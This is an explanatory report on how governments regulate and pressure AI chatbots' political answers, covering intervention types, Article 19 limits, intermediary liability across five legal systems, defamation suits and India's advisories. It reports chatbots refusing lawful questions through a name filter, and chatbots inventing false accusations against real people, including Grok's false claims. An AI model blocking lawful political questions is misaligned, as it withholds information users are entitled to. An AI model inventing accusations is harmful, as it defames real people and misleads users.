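# How governments regulate and pressure what AI chatbots say about politics, and what this means for a model used worldwide

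## Why do governments care what a chatbot says about politics, and how can they influence it?

People in most countries now ask chatbots political questions. In February 2024 a user in India asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". India's junior minister for information technology, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal code, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024).

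Companies such as Google offer much the same chatbot in Delhi, Bangkok, Berlin and Chicago. A sentence that is ordinary commentary in one city can be a crime in another, and no single wording will comply with every country's laws. This problem applies to all political speech, which here means statements about leaders, governments, parties, elections, contested history, or ethnic and religious groups in public life.

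Part of the reason governments care is reach. Within three years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people had taken up chatbots for learning, work and entertainment, as Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) note in *That Violates My Policies*, a comparison of AI speech law in six jurisdictions. A chatbot also tends to give one composed answer where a search engine gives a page of links, so its wording carries more weight. And one system often serves many products. The same model may sit beneath a company's own chatbot, a bank's customer-service tool and an independent writing app, which is why the model was the object of study in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). (The Board is the independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions; an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind today's chatbots.)

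Some officials want to stop chatbots from producing incitement against minorities, while others want to spare a leader embarrassment. The same legal tool can be used for either purpose.

### Where an answer can be changed

A chatbot is a product that a company builds around a model, the trained system that produces the text. The model writes one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next, usually choosing among the likely candidates partly at random. People can shape the result in at least six places before it reaches a reader.

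The predictions depend on training data, the huge collection of text from which the model learns which words go together. Paul Paras, a software developer, explained the Modi answer in Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* (2024) by saying that the more articles link Modi with fascism, the more a model will connect them. Conversely, if a state has cleared its websites of criticism, a model trained on them has less criticism to repeat.

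The next stage is post-training, in which the developer rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others. This strongly influences whether the model offers an opinion, sets out several views or declines. A refusal here means any response that does not do what the user asked, whether the model declines openly or evades the request.

The remaining places lie outside the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the chatbot's operator puts before every question, for example to stay neutral about elections. Filters are separate programs that check each question and answer and can block either. Many chatbots also search the web and summarise the results, so a page missing from the results will probably be missing from the answer. Finally, the surrounding app determines who can use the service, in which countries and with what warnings.

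An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and for one country only. Changes made in training stay with the model wherever it is used, including in products that other firms build on it, and the Oversight Board warns that those firms may find restrictions made this way much harder to override. To test for the effects of training, the Board accessed its ten models through programming interfaces instead of consumer apps, switched off the cloud companies' optional safety filters and used one bland system prompt throughout. Even so, it could not determine whether a given pattern came from the data, from post-training or from a deliberate restriction. A model's own explanation for a refusal is not a reliable account of the cause.

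Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested models from eight companies and found differences in how openly they treated contentious subjects. They argue that the companies' design choices must play a decisive role, since the underlying training data are unlikely to vary much. That is plausible for rival American models but less convincing for a comparison between American and Chinese ones, because China regulates training data directly. The researchers also report that no provider discloses its datasets, so outsiders cannot check the assumption.

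### What the disputed statements are about

Statements about leaders and governments cause the most familiar disputes. Thailand's lèse-majesté law makes it a crime to insult the king, and many republics have insult laws that protect presidents or officials. Defamation remains a crime in 160 countries, according to a UNESCO count cited by the Oversight Board. Many of these laws are not used, so the count overstates the danger to an ordinary critic. The Board therefore looked for active enforcement as well as the existence of a law, and classed Thailand as restrictive and two other monarchies, Japan and the United Kingdom, as permissive.

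Some governments also restrict what people can say about history and minorities. France, for example, punishes the denial of Nazi crimes against humanity. Laws like this, which penalize claims about the past, are often called memory laws. Germany's criminal code punishes incitement to hatred against groups such as national, racial or religious ones.

One answer can fall under several of these headings. Gemini's reply about Modi also mentioned violence by his party, the BJP, against religious minorities. The minister saw the reply as an attack on a leader, but a member of one of those minorities might call it a plain and important description of public life.

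### Five means of influence

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* sorts these interventions into five types. The Initiative is a forum in which technology companies, investors, academics and civil-society groups work on free expression and privacy. Its brief covers the whole AI industry, including chips and data centres, but the stages that matter for political speech are the building of a model and its use by the public. The examples below come from the brief, but this section groups them by whether a measure takes effect before or after a model's release.

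| Type of intervention | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | China requires training data to reflect "core socialist values" and companies to file a security self-assessment | Russia, Turkey and China block some AI services entirely |
| Soft guidance | Australia publishes voluntary ethics principles for AI | A US standards agency offers a voluntary risk framework to organisations that use AI |
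| Investment | France and Switzerland support domestic models | South Korea helps small firms pay for AI applications |
| Procurement | Chile sets standards for public AI tenders | A US order of July 2025 reserves federal contracts for systems free of "top-down ideological bias" |
| Informal intervention | British ministers secured companies' agreement to safety tests before launch | Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias |

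All five types can therefore operate before or after a release, but they don't affect political answers equally. Most of the soft guidance in the brief concerns fairness, safety or accountability in general, and much of the investment goes to computing power or to languages that commercial developers neglect. Funding still gives a government influence over what a national model learns, which can mean better coverage of a minority language or a narrower account of the country's politics. An advisory, a notice telling companies what the government expects of them, is formally soft guidance, but companies may well treat it as an order if its legal force is unclear and the sender also controls licences.

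Informal pressure usually comes after release because officials are reacting to an answer that has already caused embarrassment. Members of the US Congress, for example, wrote to xAI after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and violent posts. The Global Network Initiative uses the American term "jawboning" for a harsher form of pressure, in which officials threaten regulation or withhold benefits to make a company change its model without a legal order.

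The line between before and after is also less firm than the table suggests. A purchasing condition applies to finished products, but a company that wants the contract has good reason to train its next model to meet the condition. The brief argues that restrictions on what goes into a model are hard to reverse and likely to have unintended effects. It advises governments that must restrict something to restrict outputs, and only those with illegal content.

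### The yardstick: Article 19

Most organisations that criticise these measures judge them by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. The article protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Applying it doesn't require deciding whether a machine has speech rights, because the person who asks the question has a right to seek an answer.

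States may restrict this freedom if they pass a test with three parts. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), in which the experts who monitor the treaty interpret the article, sets out each of them:

- Legality: the restriction must rest on a law that is public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and that does not give officials unlimited discretion.
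- Legitimate aim: the restriction must serve a purpose on a closed list, namely the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- Necessity: the state must show a specific threat and a direct, immediate connection between the expression and that threat, and it must choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

Informal pressure has difficulty passing the first step, because a minister's phone call has no text that a company or a citizen could read in advance. The Global Network Initiative says more mildly that soft and informal measures have more difficulty meeting requirements for notice and due process.

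The test protects some kinds of disputed political speech much more than others, and it protects criticism of leaders most strongly. The Committee holds that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism and that an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. When it mentions lèse-majesté laws by name, it only "expresses concern", which is softer than people often report. The Oversight Board goes further and calls laws that penalise criticism of authority incompatible with the covenant. Other parts of the comment give this stronger reading good support. There, the Committee tells states not to prohibit criticism of institutions and rejects any ban on a website or "information dissemination system" publishing material solely because it may be critical of the government. The Committee was thinking of websites and search engines when it wrote this in 2011, but the wording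 fits chatbots fairly well.

The Committee considers laws that penalise opinions about historical facts incompatible with the covenant, even when the opinion is wrong. But in *Faurisson v. France*, in 1996, it had accepted a Holocaust denier's conviction on the ground that the restriction protected the Jewish community from antisemitism. The 2011 comment cites that case both on memory laws and on the protection of religious communities. Whether a Holocaust-denial law is compatible with the covenant therefore depends on whether the denial works as an attack on living people, which is hard for a filter to judge.

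The covenant generally limits restrictions on speech, but it requires them for incitement against minorities. Article 20 obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Such a prohibition must still pass the three-part test, and the Committee does not allow it to cover blasphemy in general or criticism of religious leaders.

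The covenant is of limited use as a standard for chatbots because it binds states, not companies. A separate UN text, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, asks companies that face conflicting demands to "seek ways to honor" international rights principles, but it doesn't settle what a company should do when local law forbids it from honoring them.

The covenant's other weakness is that some states have not joined it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* lists about 175 parties. China signed in 1998 but has never ratified, and the database does not list Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Singapore or Myanmar at all. India, Russia, Turkey, Thailand and the United States are all parties, but ratification is a poor guide to practice. Thailand has been a party since 1996 and still enforces its lèse-majesté law. The United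 States ratified with a declaration that the covenant's rights provisions are not enforceable in its courts without further legislation.

### How a chatbot differs from a social network

A government can order a social network to take down particular posts or accounts. In early 2024, the Reuters Institute reports, the Indian government ordered X to take down accounts that were covering a farmers' protest, and X complied, noting that the orders carried penalties including imprisonment and saying publicly that it disagreed. The network can also geoblock posts or accounts, withholding them from users in one country while leaving them up for everyone else.

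A chatbot composes an answer when somebody asks, rather than publishing a post, and usually only that person sees it. The next person to ask may get a different answer. Pranesh Prakash, an Indian technology-policy expert, objected to the minister's complaint for this reason. Scroll.in quotes him as saying that such models can give one answer at one moment and "an opposing answer at another". Because answers can vary in this way, the Oversight Board asked each model each of its questions five times.

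A government that wants a chatbot to stop saying a particular sentence therefore has to ask for a broader change in how the system handles the subject. That change also applies to answers the system hasn't written yet, so a change meant to stop an insult can easily affect the answer to a student's factual question. Companies have technical ways to vary answers by country, but a block on one known post is much easier to limit to one country.

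In other respects, chatbots make censorship easier. A government can put pressure on one provider, the company that develops the model or offers the chatbot, instead of tracing and frightening thousands of authors. The censorship can also be harder to notice, because an altered answer can appear without the notice or angry author that a deleted post may leave behind, and a reader who never saw the earlier version has nothing to compare it with.

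Chatbots also change who the author is. On a social network, users write the posts and the company carries them, so many countries' laws treat the company more leniently, as an intermediary. When a user asks a chatbot a question, the provider's own system writes the reply. Chandrasekhar accused Google of breaking Rule 3(1)(b) of India's intermediary rules, which sets out what intermediaries must not host, publish or transmit, even though no other user had written the sentence about Modi.

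## Who is legally responsible for a chatbot's answer?

Chandrasekhar's complaint about Gemini relied on India's rules for intermediaries. Many countries give intermediaries a safe harbour, which frees them from liability for other people's content if they meet certain conditions. Indian law has not yet settled whether Google can be an intermediary for a sentence its own system composed.

Legislators created safe harbours because a company that hosts millions of posts cannot read them all. If it were liable for every post, it would have good reason to delete anything doubtful. Outlook Business' *What Is Safe Harbour and Why Is India Rethinking It* describes the Indian version as a way to let the internet grow without making platforms responsible for every user's actions. Someone harmed by a post can still seek a remedy from the person who wrote it.

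This reasoning fits chatbots poorly, because if the law exempts the company, there may be no author left to sue. Providers can argue that the user asked for the text, that the model learned from other people's writing, and that no employee saw or chose the words. These arguments are stronger when a chatbot quotes a newspaper and links to it, which is close to what a search engine does, than when it merges three articles into an accusation that none of them made.

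Losing a safe harbour does not by itself make a company liable. The claimant must still show that the answer broke another law, such as defamation law, and that law has its own conditions and defences.

### Four candidates

The first candidate is the user. Someone who asks whether a minister is corrupt has not made an accusation, but someone who coaxes a model into an insult, or copies its reply into an article, plays a larger part in the statement. According to Nolo's *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and Libel*, users who publish a model's output are more likely targets for a defamation claim. xAI, the company behind Grok, made a similar argument when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Other plaintiffs were suing xAI at the time on the opposite theory, that the company was responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against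 a user tests who is responsible*). The case does not involve political speech, but it raises the same dispute over who makes the output.

The developer trains the model and can reduce its errors, though it may know little about the products other firms build on it. The company that offers the chatbot writes the system prompt, chooses the filters and puts its name on the service. The platform that displays the reply makes a private answer public. In a bank's customer-service tool, three separate businesses may fill these roles. When Grok replies on X, one corporate group fills all three, since xAI bought X in March 2025.

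Lawyers interviewed for The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) thought developers, platforms and users could all be liable, depending on how much a human was involved.

### The tests in five legal systems

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act exempts intermediaries from liability for third-party information. Section 2(1)(w) defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to that record. To qualify for the exemption, a service that does more than provide access must not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. It must also take the care that government rules require, and it loses the exemption if it ignores a valid order to remove material.

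On a plain reading, a reply that a chatbot composes fails this test because it involves no third party's record and the model selects every word. But the definition is broad, and a provider could argue that the user initiates each exchange.

In July 2026, a member of India's lower house asked the government whether chatbots are intermediaries, and whether it would issue guidelines separating systems that help people reach other people's content from systems that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for information technology, replied in writing on 29 July that a service's status "depends upon the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law. The news agency ANI reported his reply in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He did not say which functions count, and he announced no guidelines.

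The reply rejects a single answer for all chatbots but gives a company no way to work out its own position in advance. It also lets officials demand that a chatbot company meet an intermediary's duties and later argue that it never had an intermediary's protection. The amended rules of February 2026 do not help, because their definition of synthetic content covers audio and visual material, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026). So far, the threat of removing safe harbour has mostly not been carried out. The home ministry told a parliamentary committee that the authorities had taken no action against any intermediary, ThePrint reports.

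**European Union.** Article 6 of the Digital Services Act exempts a service from liability for user-provided information it stores, as long as the service does not know that the content is illegal, or removes it promptly on finding out. The EU's Court of Justice developed the main limit on this exemption under an older directive. In *Google France* (2010), it asked whether the service's conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive", and in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it denied the exemption to a marketplace that plays an active role, for example by helping sellers present or promote their offers. The Act's preamble includes this limit and adds that the exemption does not cover information that comes from the service itself.

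A chatbot's operator therefore has difficulty qualifying as a protected host, because writing a reply looks more active than promoting a seller's listing, and the reply is hardly information that a user provided. Even a protected host can face an injunction, because Article 6 lets courts order a service to stop an infringement.

**United States.** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the strongest of these protections. It bars treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". But the statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so a company that helped create a statement loses protection for it. A writer in Reason concludes that ChatGPT is itself the content provider.

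But Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending the protection as far as possible. He said some had excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies the protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

The closest rulings concern social networks. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that Meta's AI tools had contributed to the content of advertisements. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reads *Bouck* and an earlier case against Meta as turning on their facts rather than on a fixed rule, and advises companies to keep hosting content separate from generating it. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that *Bouck* is an early ruling that binds no other court. Even a provider that could use Section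 230 would now get less protection from it on the west coast, where the federal appeals court held in August 2026 that the section is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, who write for the technology site Techdirt, object that the section was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases early, before the legal bills grew.

**China.** Article 9 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, makes the provider responsible as a *producer* of online information content, rather than starting from a safe harbour. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (by retraining, for instance) and report to the authorities. These are duties to the state, which also tests chatbots before release. Private claims can be harder to win. In a case that became public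 in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a user's claim over false information about a university because he had not shown that the provider was at fault.

Under Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court found this partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for most unlawful posts if they fail to act after being notified, even without a court order. They must also act without waiting for a notice when some kinds of grave content, such as incitement to anti-democratic acts, spread on a mass scale. The court kept the court-order requirement for offences against honour, which include defamation.

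The ruling also presumes liability when content is distributed through artificial networks of "chatbots or robots". The judges seem to have meant automated accounts that spread posts, not assistants that answer questions, but a claimant could argue that the wording covers both. Because the whole ruling concerns third-party content, an answer that a chatbot composes itself most likely falls under Brazil's ordinary civil liability law.

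### What courts have decided about false answers

The provider won the first American judgment. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. After several failed attempts, the chatbot invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money, according to Tedone (2026) in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that it was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI anyway, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him on three grounds.

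The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, since OpenAI had warned of errors and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data. It also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had not shown what a careful publisher would have done differently, and as a public figure he had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Finally, Walters admitted he had suffered no damage.

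The court measured OpenAI against "a reasonable publisher", which implies that the company's care mattered, not Riehl's. It did not otherwise address who was speaking. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks little can be learned from the case because it was so weak. He also notes that few such lawsuits could succeed if warnings are enough to defeat a claim.

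Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has brought two stronger cases. He sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely said that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, so no court ruled on the case, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. He then sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg.

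In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had not invoked Section 230, and for the purposes of its motion it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory. It argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements, had not shown malice, and had not properly claimed damage. Adams did not follow *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, whereas she had no record of which warnings Google's users saw. Starbuck had also sent Google's lawyers two notices before the 22 statements appeared, and she thought it possible that the responsible staff had known of the problem and done nothing.

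Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He relied on the chatbot's own statements that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had engineered a bias against him. Models' statements about their own design are unreliable, and Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he called a habitual liar. Adams let the allegations stand only because in Delaware a claim has to be possible, not probable, at this stage. She called the theory of engineered bias "sensational" but left it to be tested later. Her ruling lets the case continue, and nobody has yet found Google liable.

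German courts have been much more direct about who is responsible. In August 2025 Grok, replying to a user on X, listed German organisations that it said depended heavily on state money. One was Campact, a campaigning association, which denies receiving any. The Hamburg regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), prohibited the claim in an interim order that September, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that readers would take the post as fact, especially because Grok describes its answers as fact-based. It also held the account's operator responsible for the statements because the operator had "at any rate" adopted them by presenting them on the account. xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true.

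The court took jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the court did not rely on Grok merely being available in Germany. This matters for a company that serves one model everywhere.

The Munich regional court went further in May 2026, holding that an AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results, was Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026). The overview had described a publishing house as known for dubious business practices. It had mixed up information about the publisher and other companies, and the source it cited first did not mention the publisher. Google argued that it was only displaying third parties' information. The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims found in none of the linked pages. Google could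 therefore not use the exemption in Article 6.

Google also argued that users know they should check the links. The judges compared users who read only the chatbot's answer to people who read only a newspaper's front page, whom German law protects from a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges also said the publisher would lack protection if Google were not liable, because the accusation did not appear on the linked pages and the publisher could not sue the people who wrote them.

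Both German orders are interim measures from courts of first instance, and they prohibit statements without awarding damages. German law does not require fault for such a prohibition, so the claimants did not have to show anything like actual malice. Google asked for the order against it to apply only in Germany, but the court's wording of the prohibition contains no such limit.

### Is the output protected speech, and whose?

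In the United States, the First Amendment could protect a chatbot's answer even where no safe harbour does. The main ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app for months, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

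In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her provisional view.

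A provider has two main defenses for its chatbot's output. The first is that the output is the provider's own expression, because training and instructions reflect editorial choices. The Supreme Court treated a social network's curation of posts as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether this holds when an algorithm does more than carry out a human's choice. The second defense is the reader's right to receive information, which Character Technologies invoked. It suits political answers better because it doesn't require a human author, and it resembles the protection that Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives to people who seek information.

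A company that claims a chatbot's answers as its own expression weakens its defense under Section 230, which covers only information provided by someone else. A federal appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where it treated the app's recommendations as TikTok's own speech and therefore outside Section 230.

*Walters* and *Starbuck* suggest that a chatbot's answers have some constitutional protection, but they don't settle who holds it. Both courts applied the First Amendment's actual-malice rule to companies whose systems had composed the text, without explaining why a statement that no person wrote should qualify.

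### One reply under five laws

Suppose a user on X tags Grok and asks whether a named minister is honest, and Grok publicly and falsely replies that she is corrupt and took bribes from a builder. Some courts might treat the word "corrupt" alone as an opinion, but the claim about bribes is a statement of fact. The table gives the most likely result under each law, though no court has decided exactly this case. Because the authorities in mainland China block X, the row for China covers a similar chatbot offered there.

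| Law | Who is liable | On what condition | What removes the liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Probably xAI; X too if it ignores a valid removal order | The reply meets the legal test for defamation and section 79 does not apply | A finding that Grok is an intermediary that took due care; truth, if publication served the public good |
| EU (German law) | xAI, as operator of the account | A false factual claim that harms her reputation; an injunction needs no fault | Proof that the claim is true; Article 6 is unlikely to help xAI |
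| United States | xAI | She proves falsity and actual malice | Truth or opinion; lack of malice, which warnings may support; Section 230, if a court extends it |
| China | The provider, as producer of the content | The reply falls under the state's list of prohibited content, which does not require falsity | No safe harbour; the provider must stop, remove, retrain and report |
| Brazil | Probably xAI, under ordinary civil law | Unlawful harm to her honour | Truth and public interest may help; the court-order rule protects X for users' posts, less clearly for Grok's |

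X's ownership complicates its position. If a separate company ran Grok's account, X could treat the reply like any other user's post. But Article 6 doesn't protect a platform from liability for posts by users who act under its authority or control, and a court could well put Grok in that category. In most of these legal systems, the person who asked the question faces little legal risk unless he repeats the accusation. Even repeating it may be protected in the United States, because Section 230 also covers users who pass on another provider's information.

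The minister's best chance in an American court is to send xAI a clear correction. If Grok then repeats the claim, she can argue that the company knew it was false. In Germany, the Hamburg court's reasoning doesn't strictly require a notice. The Munich judges considered requiring one before a duty to check arises, but they didn't have to decide because the publisher had already complained twice.

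### Does liability make chatbots refuse lawful questions?

Liability may push providers to have their chatbots decline to discuss named politicians. One false accusation can bring a lawsuit, while a good answer about a minister earns almost nothing. The company can't check every reply in advance, and it loses little by declining. The judge in the Georgia case reasoned that OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT at all if it were liable for every error, however careful it had been.

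In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Late in 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write his name or the names of several other people, some of whom had also complained about false answers. This strongly suggests a filter on names. Voters who wanted to ask about their mayor's record or the scandal lost lawful answers as well as the false one.

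But liability can also lead to better answers. Clay Calvert, a media-law scholar, argued in a commentary for AEI (2025) that *Walters* rewards companies for warning users and working to reduce errors. In the Munich case, for example, the overview was still much the same eight days after the publisher's first complaint, but later versions expressly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google had told the judges that liability would make AI in search impossible, but they found that it had offered nothing to support this.

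People who campaign against governments also need protection from invented claims. Campact is a political organisation, and a false statement that it depends on federal money could damage its credibility with the public.

The risk that chatbots will refuse to answer probably depends more on what providers are liable for than on whether they are liable. If providers are liable only for false statements of fact that they leave uncorrected after a clear notice, true answers are safe and correcting errors is usually the sensible response. Providers, especially small ones, are much more tempted to block whole subjects if they are liable for every error without notice. Goldman observes that OpenAI practically sets the industry standard by which courts judge its care, and smaller rivals may not be able to afford to meet it. Where the law prohibits even true criticism of leaders, as China's content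 rules can, accuracy gives no protection and refusing is the rational choice.

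## What has India done about chatbot answers on its leaders?

India has no statute on AI and no law against criticising its prime minister, but its government has objected to political answers from three chatbots since 2023. The first was Google's Bard, which had called OpIndia, a pro-government website, biased and unreliable. In November 2023 Chandrasekhar, the minister who later complained about Gemini, said that bias in AI broke the 2021 intermediary rules (the IT Rules) and that users could complain, according to Scroll's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI*.

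### Gemini and the question about Modi

Three months later, someone asked Gemini, Bard's successor, whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini attributed the accusation to "some experts" rather than making it directly. Later accounts often left out that attribution. A year later, The Wire, an Indian news site, wrote that Gemini had called Modi a fascist. Screenshots from the time of the original exchange also showed Gemini avoiding the same question about Donald Trump, and much of the complaint about bias was based on that contrast.

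Chandrasekhar called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious", according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. He cited Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and criminal law, but didn't explain how the reply broke the rule.

The experts who spoke to Scroll could not see how the rule applied. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer, said it covers only information from third parties, not a chatbot's own replies. Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that the IT Rules don't mention bias. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the technology-policy outlet Medianama, argued that a chat is private until somebody posts a screenshot of it. That argument may not protect a company from a defamation claim, because a statement made to just one other person can be defamatory.

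Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar answered that unreliability did not exempt Google from the law, and later said that Google had apologised. On 12 March 2024 Google announced that Gemini would stop answering some kinds of election questions in India. This may not have been a response to the minister, since Google had announced similar limits for the 2024 elections in December 2023, before the dispute began.

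### Two advisories in two weeks

On 1 March 2024, with a general election weeks away, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent companies an advisory on AI. The ministry replaced it on 15 March after what *X in India* (Waghre, 2025) describes as widespread criticism.

| Subject | Advisory of 1 March | Advisory of 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Companies need the government's explicit permission to offer "under-testing" or "unreliable" models to Indian users | No permission needed |
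| Labels | Companies must warn that the output may be wrong, with a consent pop-up for users | Same warning, through a pop-up or an equivalent |
| Elections and bias | Services must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process | Unchanged |
| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits | Essentially unchanged |
| Synthetic media | Companies must label it or embed traceable metadata | Kept, with metadata that can also identify a user who alters the material |
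| Reporting | Companies must report on their compliance within 15 days | No report, but immediate compliance |

Critics focused mostly on the permission requirement, since every language model is unreliable to some degree and a ministry could have used the clause to hold back any of them. The line on bias matters more for political answers, and the second advisory kept it. Neither advisory defines bias, so an official who thought Gemini's reply about Modi was biased could cite the second as easily as the first.

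Critics also doubted that the ministry had the power to issue either document. The Information Technology Act lets the government make binding rules but requires it to publish them in the official gazette and lay them before Parliament. The government did neither with the advisories. The ministry said they applied duties that companies already had under the IT Rules. But the Internet Governance Project observes that those rules do not explicitly count AI models as intermediaries or publishers, and the duty to seek permission had no visible basis in them.

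Chandrasekhar defended the advisory by saying it would help shield AI companies from liability. He also said that it was aimed at "significant platforms" and that startups need not apply for permission, though the text made no such exception. Startups would therefore have had to rely on a minister's public remark that contradicted his own ministry's document. No court appears to have ruled on either advisory.

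### Grok's answers in Hindi

In March 2025 a satirical account on X asked Grok who was more honest, Modi or Rahul Gandhi, the best-known opposition leader. Grok chose Gandhi, citing "public perception trends" and criticism of Modi for avoiding accountability (Kapoor, 2025, *Unfiltered with Grok*, for the German broadcaster DW). Indian users then sent Grok a flood of political questions, and it answered some of them in Hindi or a mix of Hindi and English, with swearwords.

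Users asked Grok to list Modi's false claims. They also asked it to name the influencers who spread fake news, and it named mostly right-wing accounts. Supporters of Modi's party, the BJP, tried to use the chatbot for their own side by asking it for lists of "anti-Hindu" accounts, one of which included a comedian who rarely discusses politics. Waghre's impression was that most answers leaned away from right-wing views, but he notes that nobody had analysed them statistically.

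DW put its own questions to Grok and checked the replies. They included an opinion, that the BJP and its allies were the greatest threat to Indian democracy, and a factual claim, that communal violence (violence between religious groups) had fallen by 7% since 2017. DW found that it had risen, and cited a research centre's count of an 84% increase in 2024 alone. The claim appeared in an answer that dismissed the idea that Hinduism was under threat. Grok had become popular for its candour, but this was a serious factual error on one of the country's most dangerous subjects.

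The ministry contacted X but sent no formal notice at the time. According to The Wire, which drew on several newspapers, officials were trying to work out whether the user, xAI or X was responsible. They objected mainly to the profanity. An unnamed government source told The Times of India that people whose questions drew "inflammatory" replies could face criminal action.

The threat to prosecute users may have mattered more than anything officials said to X. Apar Gupta, the founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, told DW that many Indians ask a chatbot questions because they are afraid to say the same things themselves. Users who fear prosecution for their questions lose that protection, even if Grok's answers don't change.

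The Indian government seems to have taken no formal action over Grok's political answers. The ministry sent X a formal notice about Grok in January 2026, but it concerned sexualised images of women. Waghre found the government's tone in 2025 noticeably milder than it had been with Google. He links this to Elon Musk's closeness to the Trump administration and Musk's plans to sell Starlink internet and Tesla cars in India. This explanation is plausible, but no official has confirmed it.

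### How officials remove posts

Indian officials have much stronger tools against posts than against chatbots' answers. Under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, the central government can order a service to block content, but only on listed grounds, including national security and public order. The Blocking Rules of 2009 add a review committee and, in ordinary cases, a chance to respond. They also keep the orders confidential. People responsible for a service that disobeys can go to prison for up to seven years.

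Section 79(3)(b) removes an intermediary's safe harbour if it ignores a government notice about unlawful content. In theory, X could leave the post up and defend it in court. But few companies will risk prosecution over a stranger's post, so a notice usually has the effect of an order without the safeguards of section 69A.

The home ministry's Sahyog portal lets many government bodies send these notices directly to companies. Waghre reports that within a few months the railways issued seven, over posts about overcrowded trains or vandalism. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes two police notices about posts by Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist. One of his posts showed a Hindu activist announcing that he would hold a ritual at an Islamic seminary. Gupta says inspectors sent both notices without their superiors' knowledge. This would be irregular, because since November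 2025 the rules have required a much more senior officer to authorise a police notice.

Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India on legal grounds between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. That total includes every kind of content, so it doesn't show how many of the items were political.

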